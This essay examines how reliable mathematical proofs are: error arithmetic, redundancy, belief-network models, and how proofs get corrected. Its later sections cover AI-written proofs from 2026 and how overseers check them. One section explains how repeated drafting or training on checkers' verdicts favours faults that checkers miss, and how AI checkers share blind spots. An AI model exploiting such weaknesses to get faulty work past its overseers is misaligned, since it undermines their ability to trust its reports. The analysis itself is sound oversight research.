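A person who reads a derivation may accept a bad step because the text makes it sound natural. Someone who tries to derive the conclusion from the premises without seeing the text can't be misled in this way. They can still make the same mistake independently, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, especially if the problem makes that mistake likely. Rederiving is also much more work, and failing to reach the conclusion doesn't show that it is false.

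Checking a result by a different method reduces the risk of repeating the same mistake. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) gives several examples of results that mathematicians first established with computers and later confirmed without them. In 1973, for instance, Charles Sims used specialised programs to prove that a very large algebraic structure exists. Other mathematicians eventually found proofs that needed no computer, so a programming error could not have affected those proofs.

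Some results have had no such confirmation. In 1989 Clement Lam finished a computer search indicating that a geometric arrangement called a projective plane of order 10 does not exist. The search took about 2,000 hours on a supercomputer. Lam would not call the result a proof because programming mistakes are so easy to make. He asked for an independent verification or, better still, a theoretical explanation. Hales reported in 2013 that nobody had yet verified the result independently.

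People preparing the published Kepler proof for a computer found a gap that a large panel had missed. This preparation requires them to write out arguments that a reader might accept in summary. One case can't show how often such preparation finds missed errors, or whether another ordinary reading would have found the gap.

#### Looking for a counterexample

A checker can also ignore the derivation and try to show that its conclusion is false. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that a fifth power can't be the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search found that

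27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can confirm this by multiplication. This one line would have shown that any long proof of Euler's conjecture was faulty, even if every reader had approved every step.

Searching for a counterexample misses different errors from reading the derivation. It can expose a fault that no reader would recognise, but not if the conclusion is true despite the faulty derivation, or if no counterexample can be found. A failed search may be very weak evidence that the conclusion is true, since Euler's conjecture stood for almost two centuries before someone found a counterexample. A failed search is most informative when a false conclusion would probably have failed in one of the cases the checker tried.

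## Why is established mathematics more reliable than the arithmetic suggests?

If one paper in three has a faulty proof, a theorem that depends on five papers has only about a 13 per cent chance of a sound derivation, and many theorems depend on far more than five. By this arithmetic, mathematicians should keep discovering that results they have used for decades are false. This rarely happens, so the model of a proof as a single chain must be incomplete.

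Hamami's *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* gives two kinds of evidence that mathematicians are mostly right about the proofs they accept. Few major theorems have gone back to being conjectures because someone found a fault in the proof. And attempts to rewrite accepted proofs so that a computer can check every step nearly always succeed, as they did for the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map).

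Formal checking is the stronger evidence, but people mostly apply it to textbook material and celebrated theorems, which many readers have already examined. It also doesn't show that the original proofs were faultless. Avigad notes that formalizing a proof sometimes uncovers minor errors and omissions that have to be corrected. So Lamport's figure of one in three may be correct for new papers even if mathematics that people have studied and used for years is far more reliable.

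### Avigad's three strategies

Avigad accepts the arithmetic. If a reader has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging every step correctly is 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 2 per cent for 400. Leaving out details lowers the chance further, because the reader has less information. But people obviously can judge some proofs reliably, so Avigad infers that proofs, like well-engineered machines, have a structure that tolerates small defects. He describes three strategies that help to produce this structure.

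#### Reduce the critical information

Any whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. Nearly the same is true of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. A reader who knows the proof for ordinary integers can concentrate on the places where the two systems differ. The most important thing to check is that dividing one Gaussian integer by another can still leave a remainder smaller than the divisor. This is true, so the rest of the proof carries over.

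Suppose a proof has 100 steps, but 90 of them repeat an argument that the reader already has good reason to trust. Only ten steps carry a new risk, and at 1 per cent each the chance that all ten are right is 90 per cent instead of 37. The danger is that the two cases may be less alike than they look. For numbers of the form a + b√−5, division doesn't always leave a small enough remainder, and factorisation is no longer unique:

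6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

None of these four factors can be broken down further. A reader who trusted the resemblance without checking the remainders would accept a false theorem.

#### Expose errors

Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein showed a sum that a computer algebra system had computed. Every term was zero or more, but the system's answer was negative. Borwein considered such a blatant error a good feature of the system, because people tend to accept a wrong answer that looks right.

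Mathematicians can also work in ways that make a proof's mistakes more obvious. One is to state each lemma as generally as possible. A more general claim is more likely to be false, but it gives readers more chances to find a counterexample. Another is to collect examples where familiar rules fail. In ordinary arithmetic, (ab)² always equals a²b², and an author might assume the same of other operations. Suppose a swaps the first two of three cards and b swaps the last two. Doing a twice and then b twice leaves the cards as they were, but doing a, b, a, b does not. A reader who knows this example will notice the mistake at once.

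This strategy lowers the miss rate, m, in the earlier formulas. It works only if a reader can test the statement and thinks of a test that would expose the error.

#### Use redundancy

Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which prime numbers leave the same remainder as a square when divided by another prime, has more than two hundred published proofs. A fault in one would hardly affect anyone's confidence in the theorem. Authors also provide backup on a smaller scale when they mention a second way to justify a lemma or a single inference. Avigad calculates that if there are three independent ways to get a result and each has a 25 per cent chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64.

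Redundancy conflicts with the aim of reducing information, since a second argument gives the reader more to take in, but Avigad thinks the extra work is often worth it. He doesn't measure how much any of the strategies helps, so he explains how mathematics could be reliable but doesn't show how reliable it is.

### What a second route does to the arithmetic

If each step has a chance r of being faulty, a chain of 2k steps contains a fault with probability 1 − (1 − r)^(2k). If an author instead writes two independent chains of k steps, each enough to prove the conclusion, both contain a fault with probability (1 − (1 − r)^k)². Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, use this comparison to show how a second line of reasoning can protect a proof.

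The table applies the same reasoning to several arrangements, with r at 1 per cent:

| Arrangement | Steps written | Chance that no complete route is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of 100 steps | 100 | 63% |
| Two chains of 50, either sufficient | 100 | 16% |
| Two chains of 100, either sufficient | 200 | 40% |
| Ten stages, each with two alternative chains of 10 | 200 | 9% |
| 100 steps, each with two alternative justifications | 200 | 1% |

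Shortening the chain to 50 steps lowers the failure rate from 63 to 39 per cent, and adding a second chain lowers it further, to 16 per cent.

The last three arrangements all use 200 steps, but their chance of failure ranges from 1 to 40 per cent. Two complete proofs both fail if each contains a single fault, whereas if every stage has its own alternative, two faults do damage only when they fall in the same stage. Giving a second reason for a single lemma may therefore be worth more than it seems, and it helps to divide a proof into lemmas that can be replaced separately.

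These figures hold only if the routes fail independently. If the two chains of 50 share their first 25 steps, the chance that both fail rises from 16 to 26 per cent. Different proofs of a theorem often rely on the same earlier results, and their authors can make the same mistakes, just as separate checkers can miss the same faults. Counting published proofs therefore overstates the number of independent routes.

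### Belief in a network of claims

A typical proof refers back to the same lemmas in many places, so its claims form a network rather than one or two separate chains. Viteri and DeDeo modeled how a fallible reader comes to believe the claims in such a network.

In the model, each link between claims can support belief in both directions. A reader who believes the premises has a reason to believe what follows from them, which is deduction. A reader who already finds a consequence plausible has some reason to believe the claims that lead to it, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. Their example is the very long proof that 1 + 1 = 2 in *Principia Mathematica*. Readers already believed the sum, so deriving it gave them some evidence for the axioms.

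The simulated reader starts with a mild tendency to believe each claim, which is 75 per cent in the main examples. The reader then revisits the claims over and over, and believes or disbelieves each one depending on its neighbours in the network. The strength of a link, β, corresponds to an error rate

ε = 1 / (1 + e^(2β))

so an error rate of 1 per cent means that e^(2β) is 99. Each neighbour that the reader currently believes then multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 99, and each one that the reader disbelieves divides them by 99. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that they believe it.

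As the error rate falls, confidence jumps suddenly from doubt to near certainty. In the four cases that Viteri and DeDeo examined most closely, the jump came at an error rate of roughly 10 per cent. It happens because influence fades along any one path, but a network can have many paths between two claims, which can make up for the fading. If each extra link halved the influence of a path but doubled the number of paths, the total influence would be the same at any distance. A single chain has only one path, so it never shows the jump.

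#### The results at a 1 per cent error rate

Viteri and DeDeo applied the model to 48 proofs in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and to four texts written for human readers. Most of the Coq networks contained more than 10,000 claims. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a single chain of that length would almost certainly contain a fault. In the model, belief in the final theorem was still above 99 per cent for 36 of the 48 proofs, and the lowest figure was 93 per cent.

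The last column of the next table gives the chance that a single chain would be sound if it had one step for each claim in the human text.

| Text | Claims | Belief in the final claim | Single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's geometry | 475 | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Apollonius's *Conics* | 446 | over 99.9% | 1.1% |
| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 91% | 0.3% |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 94% | 24% |

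In both kinds of proof, a few claims support far more other claims than the average claim does, and they create many of the extra paths. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that Wiles's figure is fairly low because a paper for specialists doesn't mention common lemmas every time it relies on them, so the recorded network has fewer connections than the real one.

The networks also contain modules, which are groups of claims linked more closely to each other than to the rest. A reader can become confident in one module while still doubting others. Disbelief can spread through a network as easily as belief, but the boundaries between modules help contain it.

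If the strength of deduction stays fixed, strengthening abduction, the inference from conclusions back to premises, eventually lowers a reader's belief in the theorem. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox. When abduction is too strong, the reader's opinion of the premises depends almost entirely on their opinion of the conclusion, so even good axioms can't overcome a doubt about the conclusion.

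#### Belief is not truth

Spinoza's *Ethics* sets out philosophical claims about God, nature and the mind in the style of Euclid. Philosophers have disputed those claims since the seventeenth century, but the model's figure for the final one is 91 per cent, only three points below its figure for Fermat's Last Theorem. The figure makes sense as a description of how convinced a sympathetic reader might become, but not as the chance that a claim is true.

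Viteri and DeDeo say they are modelling how people actually reason, and that a theorem with a logical error could also produce an explosive rise in belief. Their model uses only the pattern of links, the strength of those links and the reader's initial tendency to believe. If someone repairs a faulty step in a proof without changing the links, the model gives both versions the same degree of belief.

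Premises also work differently in the model than in a derivation. When a step in a derivation needs two premises, it loses its support if either is false. In the model, believing one premise makes up for doubting the other, because belief multiplies the odds by 99 and doubt divides them by 99. The model therefore counts premises that a step needs together as separate lines of evidence, which exaggerates the proof's redundancy. Viteri and DeDeo mention that a richer model could include joint effects, but they leave them out.

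They also suggest that fatal errors might produce networks with a different shape, in which the jump to certainty doesn't happen. Testing this would require a similar collection of invalid proofs. Without one, the model helps explain why mathematicians feel certain but doesn't show that their certainty is justified. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, treat mathematics as the output of a machine that makes random errors, and argue that a claim deserves more belief when several lines of reasoning support it. That conclusion also depends on the lines of reasoning not sharing the same error.

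### Mistakes that people find and repair

People can keep checking a proof long after publication. Hamami argues that this is what makes proof better than other reliable methods. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, tests whether a large number is prime by trying smaller numbers at random. A number that isn't prime passes each trial less than a quarter of the time, so it passes 20 trials less than once in a trillion. Few long proofs are that reliable when they first appear. But more trials only reduce the remaining doubt without eliminating it, whereas enough rounds of checking and correction can remove every error from a proof whose errors are repairable.

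Suppose a proof contains ten faults, and in each round readers find and repair 60 per cent of those that remain. On average, 4 faults are left after one round, 1.6 after two and 0.1 after five. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault, about 0.2 are left after five rounds, so imperfect repairs slow the process but do not stop it. But if one of the ten faults is invisible to every reader, the number never falls below one.

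Hamami rules out this last case by definition. A fallible reader sometimes makes mistakes, but one who would miss the same fault every time counts as "defective". Hamami considers mathematicians competent as a community, citing as evidence that few important theorems have collapsed after intensive scrutiny. The only such case Hamami can think of is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which survived from 1879 until Percy Heawood found the fault in 1890. Bernstein's list suggests that there are others, such as Roos's theorem about abelian categories.

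Even if a proof eventually becomes free of errors, nobody can be sure when that has happened. Hamami accepts this but replies that mathematicians are good at estimating when a proof has had enough attention. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. Several independent groups worked through the proof before mathematicians accepted it in 2006.

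Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, also describes confidence in theorems as changing over time and coming from a social process. Pelc goes further than Hamami and denies that the possibility of a formal derivation can add any confidence, because for many theorems the derivation might be impossibly long. Avigad answers that people have now written and checked formal derivations of complex theorems. These derivations add confidence in those theorems, though most published results don't have one.

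#### Which proofs get corrected

Cook (2008) notes in *Errors in math papers not a big deal?* that "paper doesn't abort" as a faulty program does, so somebody has to go back to the proof and notice the fault before it can be corrected.

In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro argues that mathematicians have good reason to accept some proofs that contain serious mistakes. Mathematicians ask whether a proof is correct in outline and whether experts could repair it with existing methods. Perelman's papers met this standard. One group that worked through them found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of these could be fixed with Perelman's own methods.

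Requiring perfect proofs from the start would slow a review process that already takes a median of more than a year and a half at some leading journals. D'Alessandro thinks the present standard does little harm, because mathematicians review, rewrite and adapt the proofs of important results many times. Mistakes in less important papers may never be found, but few later results depend on those papers. So the average paper can be much less reliable than the mathematics people use, and readers can't infer much from publication alone about how much a proof has been corrected.

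### Why a flawed proof often has a true conclusion

A theorem usually survives when its flawed proof can be repaired. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls four substantive errors that students and colleagues had pointed out in his published work, none of which affected a paper's main message. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) describes flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust, though he also discusses accepted "proofs" that did not survive.

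One reason is that mathematicians tend to choose statements they already have reason to believe. Before they spend months on a proof, they have usually tested the statement on examples, proved special cases or seen something similar hold elsewhere. Suppose authors attempt to prove 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and finish a flawed proof for one statement in five, whether or not it is true. Of their 20 flawed proofs, 18 will have true conclusions. If only half of the statements were true, 10 of the 20 would have true conclusions, even though the proofs themselves were no worse.

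A theorem that depends on five papers is more likely to be reliable if faulty proofs usually have true conclusions. If a third of papers have faulty proofs but 95 per cent of those proofs have true conclusions, about 98 per cent of all the conclusions are true. The chance that all five papers' conclusions are true is 92 per cent, compared with a 13 per cent chance that all five proofs are sound.

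The 95 per cent figure is an assumption, and Gwern notes in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* that there is little evidence beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong or how much the errors matter. Lamport counted an incorrect result in 13 per cent of the papers he examined. At that rate, five results in a row would have only about a 50 per cent chance of all being correct. Those papers had passed refereeing, but most had probably not yet been through decades of use.

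Using a theorem also tests it, because people sometimes derive a consequence that they can check in another way. Suppose a lemma is 90 per cent likely to be true, and that a false version would still give a correct consequence half the time. Three correct consequences, if they are independent, raise the odds that the lemma is true from 9:1 to 72:1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent. If a false version would give correct consequences 95 per cent of the time, the same three successes raise the probability only to about 91 per cent. Many uses are weak tests of this kind, because people apply the theorem to ordinary cases in which even a false version would hold.

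A theorem's consequences test it only if someone has checked them separately. A hundred papers may cite the theorem, but if they merely assume it, they are no evidence that it is true, and their proofs that rely on it fail if it is false.

### A new derivation with a surprising conclusion

Avigad's first two strategies may still help with a new derivation that has a surprising conclusion nobody has used and only one route from the premises. The author can rely on familiar lemmas and state intermediate results in a form that readers can test. But a conclusion is often surprising because familiar cases suggest something else, in which case there may be no similar proof for comparison.

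Most of the other supports are missing. The conclusion rests on a single argument, so one fault leaves it without support. Nobody has tested the conclusion by applying it, and the rounds of correction that Hamami describes have not begun. In Viteri and DeDeo's model, a reader who doubted the conclusion would also become less confident in the steps.

A surprising result can at least attract scrutiny. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, contains a contradiction. Hamami recounts that Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk each found a major flaw soon afterwards, working only from an outline, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Experts had good reason to check this proof because its conclusion would have called most of mathematics into question, but an unexpected result in a neglected subject may not get the same attention.

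An ordinary conclusion may well be true even if its derivation is flawed, but a surprising one is much less likely to be. Confidence in a surprising conclusion therefore has to come almost entirely from the steps themselves, so the simple arithmetic of the chain gives a roughly correct estimate of its reliability.

A reader can try to support a result with a second, independent derivation. If both derivations have 100 steps, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the second raises the chance that at least one is sound from 37 to 60 per cent. Agreement between them would be even stronger evidence if the second author didn't know what conclusion to expect, because two faulty derivations would be unlikely to reach the same surprising statement unless they shared a mistake.

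## What changes when an AI system writes the derivation?

A derivation by an AI system usually hasn't been tested by long use, as established mathematics has. In 2026, AI systems began to produce large numbers of proofs of open mathematical problems. People have checked some of them, which gives a first indication of how often such proofs contain faults.

### What checkers have found in AI-written proofs

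#### Ten results from August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased model, in a volume called *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. According to OpenAI, the model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with AI assistance, and the model then wrote formal versions of the results for Lean to check.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 technical assessments of a ten-chapter volume of these proofs. They found that no confirmed substantive error remained in any principal result, but the reviewers had not reconstructed all ten proofs. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant but did not rederive every estimate, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one assessment each. Chapter 8, on an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture, had two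 assessments. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. Nobody has shown that any of those steps is wrong, so Sienicki and Sienicki describe the chapter's verification as incomplete.

Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and contributed to some of the reviews, so they are not independent of the assessments. They also used AI to help write the audit.

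An early audit raised a false alarm about a condition in Chapter 6, in a proof about quantum information. The condition involved the probability that an event fails, and the manuscript marked failure with a bar over the event's symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Any checker who works from extracted text, human or AI, could miss a real fault for the same reason.

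Later results support some of the conclusions, but they don't verify OpenAI's proofs. One researcher announced a stronger version of Chapter 7's theorem, which implies the original if the definitions match. Another found a counterexample to the conjecture that Chapter 4 disproves, but this supports only part of what Chapter 4 claims. The second researcher had help from an OpenAI model, so the counterexample is not fully independent of Chapter 4's argument.

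#### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. The mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. These seventeen are 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts, but that figure, like a count of errata, includes only faults that somebody had noticed.

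Liu also describes a check of eleven OpenAI preprints with OSVerify, an AI checking tool that he helped develop. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Some of the eleven may be among the fourteen revised manuscripts, so adding the two counts could count some papers twice.

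The eleven preprints probably don't overlap with the ten August results. Liu attributes the preprints to the October release, and none of the August chapters cover the subjects he names, such as Kakeya sets in four dimensions and the trilinear Hilbert transform.

The two checks also used different standards. Sienicki and Sienicki were concerned with errors in principal results, while Liu counted any nontrivial mistake, even if the main conclusion still held. So the eleven preprints might also have passed an audit of their principal results. Another difference is that all ten August results came with formal versions for Lean to check.

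A derivation with a faulty step is unsound as written, even if its author can repair it. The eleven preprints were on central problems, which may be harder than the rest, so they may not represent the October manuscripts as a whole. If they were a random sample, they would suggest that at least three quarters of those manuscripts contain a similar mistake.

#### Euclid's propositions

Errors are easier to measure on familiar theorems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the model Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge flagged proofs it found faulty, and two experts reviewed those and a sample of the others. They confirmed between 7 and 10 faulty proofs in each run, or 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. The true rates may be higher, because the experts did not read most of the proofs the judge had passed.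 The judge found no errors in one run each by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

Four propositions had a faulty proof in two of the three runs, and none had one in all three. If the runs had failed independently, we would expect an average of about 0.5 propositions with faulty proofs in two runs. An overseer who asks the same model to derive a result again therefore gets less protection than they would if the runs failed independently.

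### Volume outruns reading

AI systems can write derivations much faster than people can check them. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Tianle Liu, 2026) presents a long proof about random rotations. Finding the proof with an AI system took about three days, and repairing and auditing it took another day. Liu posted it as a preliminary report before finishing a line-by-line check of several technical derivations.

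In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced work that the two researchers thought would take them at least several months to review. They point out that publishing assumes authors have checked their work before a reviewer takes a second look. If no author has done so, the reviewer faces a higher step error rate, e.

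For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to grade AI-written solutions to competition problems step by step. A solution had 9.3 steps on average and took 90 minutes to grade, or nearly ten minutes a step. At that rate, reading a 1,000-step derivation once would take about 160 hours. Referees typically spend about nine hours on a paper, and even at that pace, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to referee the 722 October manuscripts.

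Suppose an AI system writes 100 derivations of 200 steps each, with e at 0.25 per cent. The overseer has time to read only a fifth of the steps and misses 30 per cent of the faults in them. The next table shows the chance that a derivation is sound if the overseer finds no fault in it:

| How much of the derivation the overseer reads | Chance that it is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| A fifth | 65% |
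| All | 86% |

Given 100 derivations of similar length, the overseer can read a fifth of each or read 20 in full. Because spot-checking helps so little, choosing the most important conclusions and reading their derivations in full is better.

### Fluent text gives fewer clues

The referees Greiffenhagen interviewed used clues such as a sudden loss of detail, or the author's record, to decide where to read closely. A loss of detail is a useful clue if authors tend to write differently about steps they are unsure of, but a language model can produce an equally confident and polished sentence whether or not the step follows. The author's record doesn't help in choosing among the October manuscripts, because OpenAI is the only named author of all 722.

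Nobody appears to have measured how much fluent text affects human checkers, but the effect could be large. In the earlier example of selective reading, the referee chose passages that contained 60 per cent of a paper's faults and missed 52 per cent of them all. If the chosen passages made up a fifth of the paper and the clues used to choose them were worthless, they would contain only about a fifth of the faults, and the miss rate would rise to 84 per cent.

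Readers can't detect some faults without outside information. Rethlas, an AI system that writes proofs, once needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its instructions required it to quote the full statement of any outside result, which would have meant copying text from the book. Shurui Liu explains that it cited a survey article instead, but the survey's version of the theorem left out the part that the proof needed. The reference was real and on the right subject, so a reader would have noticed the fault only by looking up the survey's theorem and comparing it with the step.

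AI-written proofs can also have an unfamiliar structure. In the Euclid experiment, about 40 per cent of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent in the standard human version. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for the human version. A reader who knows the usual proof would find it harder to skip the familiar parts and concentrate on what is new.

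But AI-written text isn't always smooth. Liu says that papers by Danus, another proof-writing system, were hard to read quickly because their steps were too compressed and their notation was unconventional. If these features appear throughout a text, they don't help a checker find the weak steps either.

### Selection favours the faults that checkers miss

Checkers affect which derivations reach the overseer. If an AI system keeps submitting drafts until one passes, or if developers train it on checkers' verdicts, the remaining faults will tend to be those with a high miss rate, m. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

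Suppose that half of all faulty drafts contain an obvious fault, which a checker misses 10 per cent of the time, and the other half contain a subtle one, which a checker misses 90 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is 50 per cent. But 90 per cent of the faulty drafts that pass contain a subtle fault, so a second checker with the same weaknesses would miss the fault in 82 per cent of the drafts that the first checker wrongly passed. A miss rate measured on unchecked drafts therefore underestimates how often an overseer will miss faults in the drafts they receive, which have already passed a check.

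Repeated attempts are especially misleading when no sound derivation exists, for example because the claim is false. If each faulty draft has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent after 20 drafts and 92 per cent after 50. An overseer who sees only the accepted draft might wrongly think a false claim had just a 5 per cent chance of passing.

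Rethlas uses a loop of this kind, in which one agent writes a proof and another, starting afresh each time, looks for errors and gaps. The first agent revises the proof until the second finds none. The calculation above may overstate the danger, because this process can remove many errors and successive drafts are not independent. But an overseer should still ask how many drafts failed before one passed.

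Selection among problems has a similar effect. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 problems and produces sound derivations for 150 and faulty ones for the rest. A checker accepts all the sound derivations and 4 per cent of the faulty ones. The 184 accepted derivations then include 34 faulty ones, or 18 per cent, even though the checker rejected 96 per cent of all faulty derivations. An overseer who receives only the accepted derivations therefore needs to know how many problems the system attempted. It also helps to reserve one checker whose verdicts aren't used to train the system or revise its drafts.

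### AI systems as checkers

AI checkers could help with the volume of work, provided that they catch enough faults and don't all miss the same ones. Pandit and colleagues used their human grades to test 29 AI checkers on 1,860 steps written by three leading models of 2025. The results for five of them were as follows:

| Checker | Faulty steps passed | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 5.7% |
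| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 1.6% |

The weaker checkers flagged almost nothing. GPT-5 caught most faulty steps, but it also flagged correct steps often enough that only about 0.3 per cent of sound 100-step derivations would pass. Newer models may do much better on both measures.

The miss rates in the table aren't quite the same as m, because the graders also counted a step as faulty if it followed correctly from an earlier mistake. Finding the first mistake is closer to an overseer's task. When asked to name the first faulty step in a faulty solution, GPT-5 was right 63 per cent of the time.

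The three models that wrote the solutions also served as checkers, and all three were best at catching the errors of the weakest author, Claude Sonnet 4. A better author may therefore help less than its lower error rate suggests. If the error rate, e, halves but the miss rate, m, doubles because the remaining errors are subtler, the residual error rate, r, stays about the same.

A majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by a small model was hardly better than one reading, but letting the model reason for longer helped substantially.

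#### Requiring the checker to write out each step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gave the checker a more demanding task than looking for faults. For each step, the AI model had to write out the reasoning in detail and list what it used from the proof and from outside sources. A proof passed only if the model could do this for every step. Sun compared this method with simpler ones on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. The figures are averages over three trials:

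| Method | Invalid proofs passed (out of 10) | Valid proofs not passed (out of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, strict method | 0 | 3 |

The strict method accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, but with so few, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. It classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as reading sentence by sentence. Its three errors were all false alarms, which Sun attributes to unstated conventions. In one proof, experts assumed that a certain group was linear, but the model did not. An overseer could avoid such false alarms by asking the author to state these assumptions.

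Sun found that the ordinary checks passed some flawed proofs that made unfamiliar false claims look rigorous. This suggests that polished text can mislead AI checkers too.

The test problems and expert comments on them were public, so some models may have seen the answers. Sun discarded any run whose logs showed that the model had come across this material. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly after a simple request to find flaws, but Sun suspects that its training may have included the material.

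#### Twelve rounds that missed an error

OSVerify uses one AI agent to propose possible errors and another to decide whether each is real and serious. Its developers tested it with a deliberately weak model and allowed each method to reject at most 5 per cent of valid solutions. Liu gives the results, which correspond to these miss rates for invalid solutions:

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify problems | Research problems |
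|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 readings | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |

On two of the three sets, a single reading could stay within the false-alarm limit only by passing everything. Voting helped, unlike in Pandit and colleagues' experiment, but dividing the work between two agents helped more.

Liu and two colleagues also used OSVerify on an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found no error in it. OSVerify, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

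If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 times. Even with an 80 per cent miss rate, that would happen only 7 per cent of the time. The twelve rounds, which all missed the error before it was found by a different method, probably shared a blind spot and so provided much less protection than their number suggests.

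OSVerify also found a major error in an AI-assisted proof of another conjecture, after another AI system had reviewed the draft. After the repair, three more AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. One of the tool's developers chose to report both successes, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses an error in a research paper.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

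If Lean accepts a formal proof, nobody has to check the individual steps. Barring a bug in Lean itself, m is effectively zero, so a long proof is as reliable as a short one. The overseer still has to check whether the formal statement means what they think it means, and whether the proof relies on any unproved assumptions.

Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. The statement that a − b is never less than zero is therefore a theorem about Lean's natural numbers, but it is false in ordinary arithmetic. A reader who didn't know this definition could accept a valid proof and draw a false conclusion from it.

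The overseer therefore has to check the statement and every definition it uses. Suppose there are 20 definitions, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of differing from the intended meaning without the overseer noticing. The chance that all 20 are right is about 90 per cent, however long the proof is. Checking definitions takes some expertise, but involves far less reading than checking the proof.

Checking the meaning of a formal statement has already proved difficult. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, and Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote that month that checking the match was still part of the review.

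A formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument is sound. Chapter 8 of the August volume has a formal proof, but a reviewer could not verify several steps in the written argument. Because the same model wrote the ten arguments and their formal proofs, a misunderstanding of the problem could affect both.

People may eventually stop reading derivations step by step. Liu reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released it as a short note and a Lean formalisation, reportedly about 17 million lines long. No person could check a derivation that long line by line, so confidence in it has to come from Lean, the definitions and the formal statement.

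### Derivations in ordinary language

An AI system might also derive an ethical or policy conclusion from principles that the overseer holds. Lean can't check such a derivation as it stands, and its words can change meaning from one line to the next:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of serious harm without their consent.
2. Driving a car exposes pedestrians to a risk of serious harm without their consent.
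3. Therefore, driving a car is wrong.

Most people who accept the first line are probably thinking of a substantial risk, such as a factory leaking poison into a river. The second line is true of careful driving only if very small risks count. The conclusion follows only if "risk" means the same thing in both lines, but if it does, most people would reject one of the lines. As in the 2 = 1 puzzle, each line looks fine until the reader compares it with another. In a derivation of several hundred steps, two uses of a word might be many pages apart, or its meaning might shift so gradually that no single step looks wrong.

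An overseer can guard against this by replacing an important word with its definition wherever it appears. The first line might become "It is wrong to expose people to even a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm without their consent." If the overseer no longer accepts that premise, they have found the problem. But replacing every word this way would be impractical, since the definitions also contain words that would need replacing.

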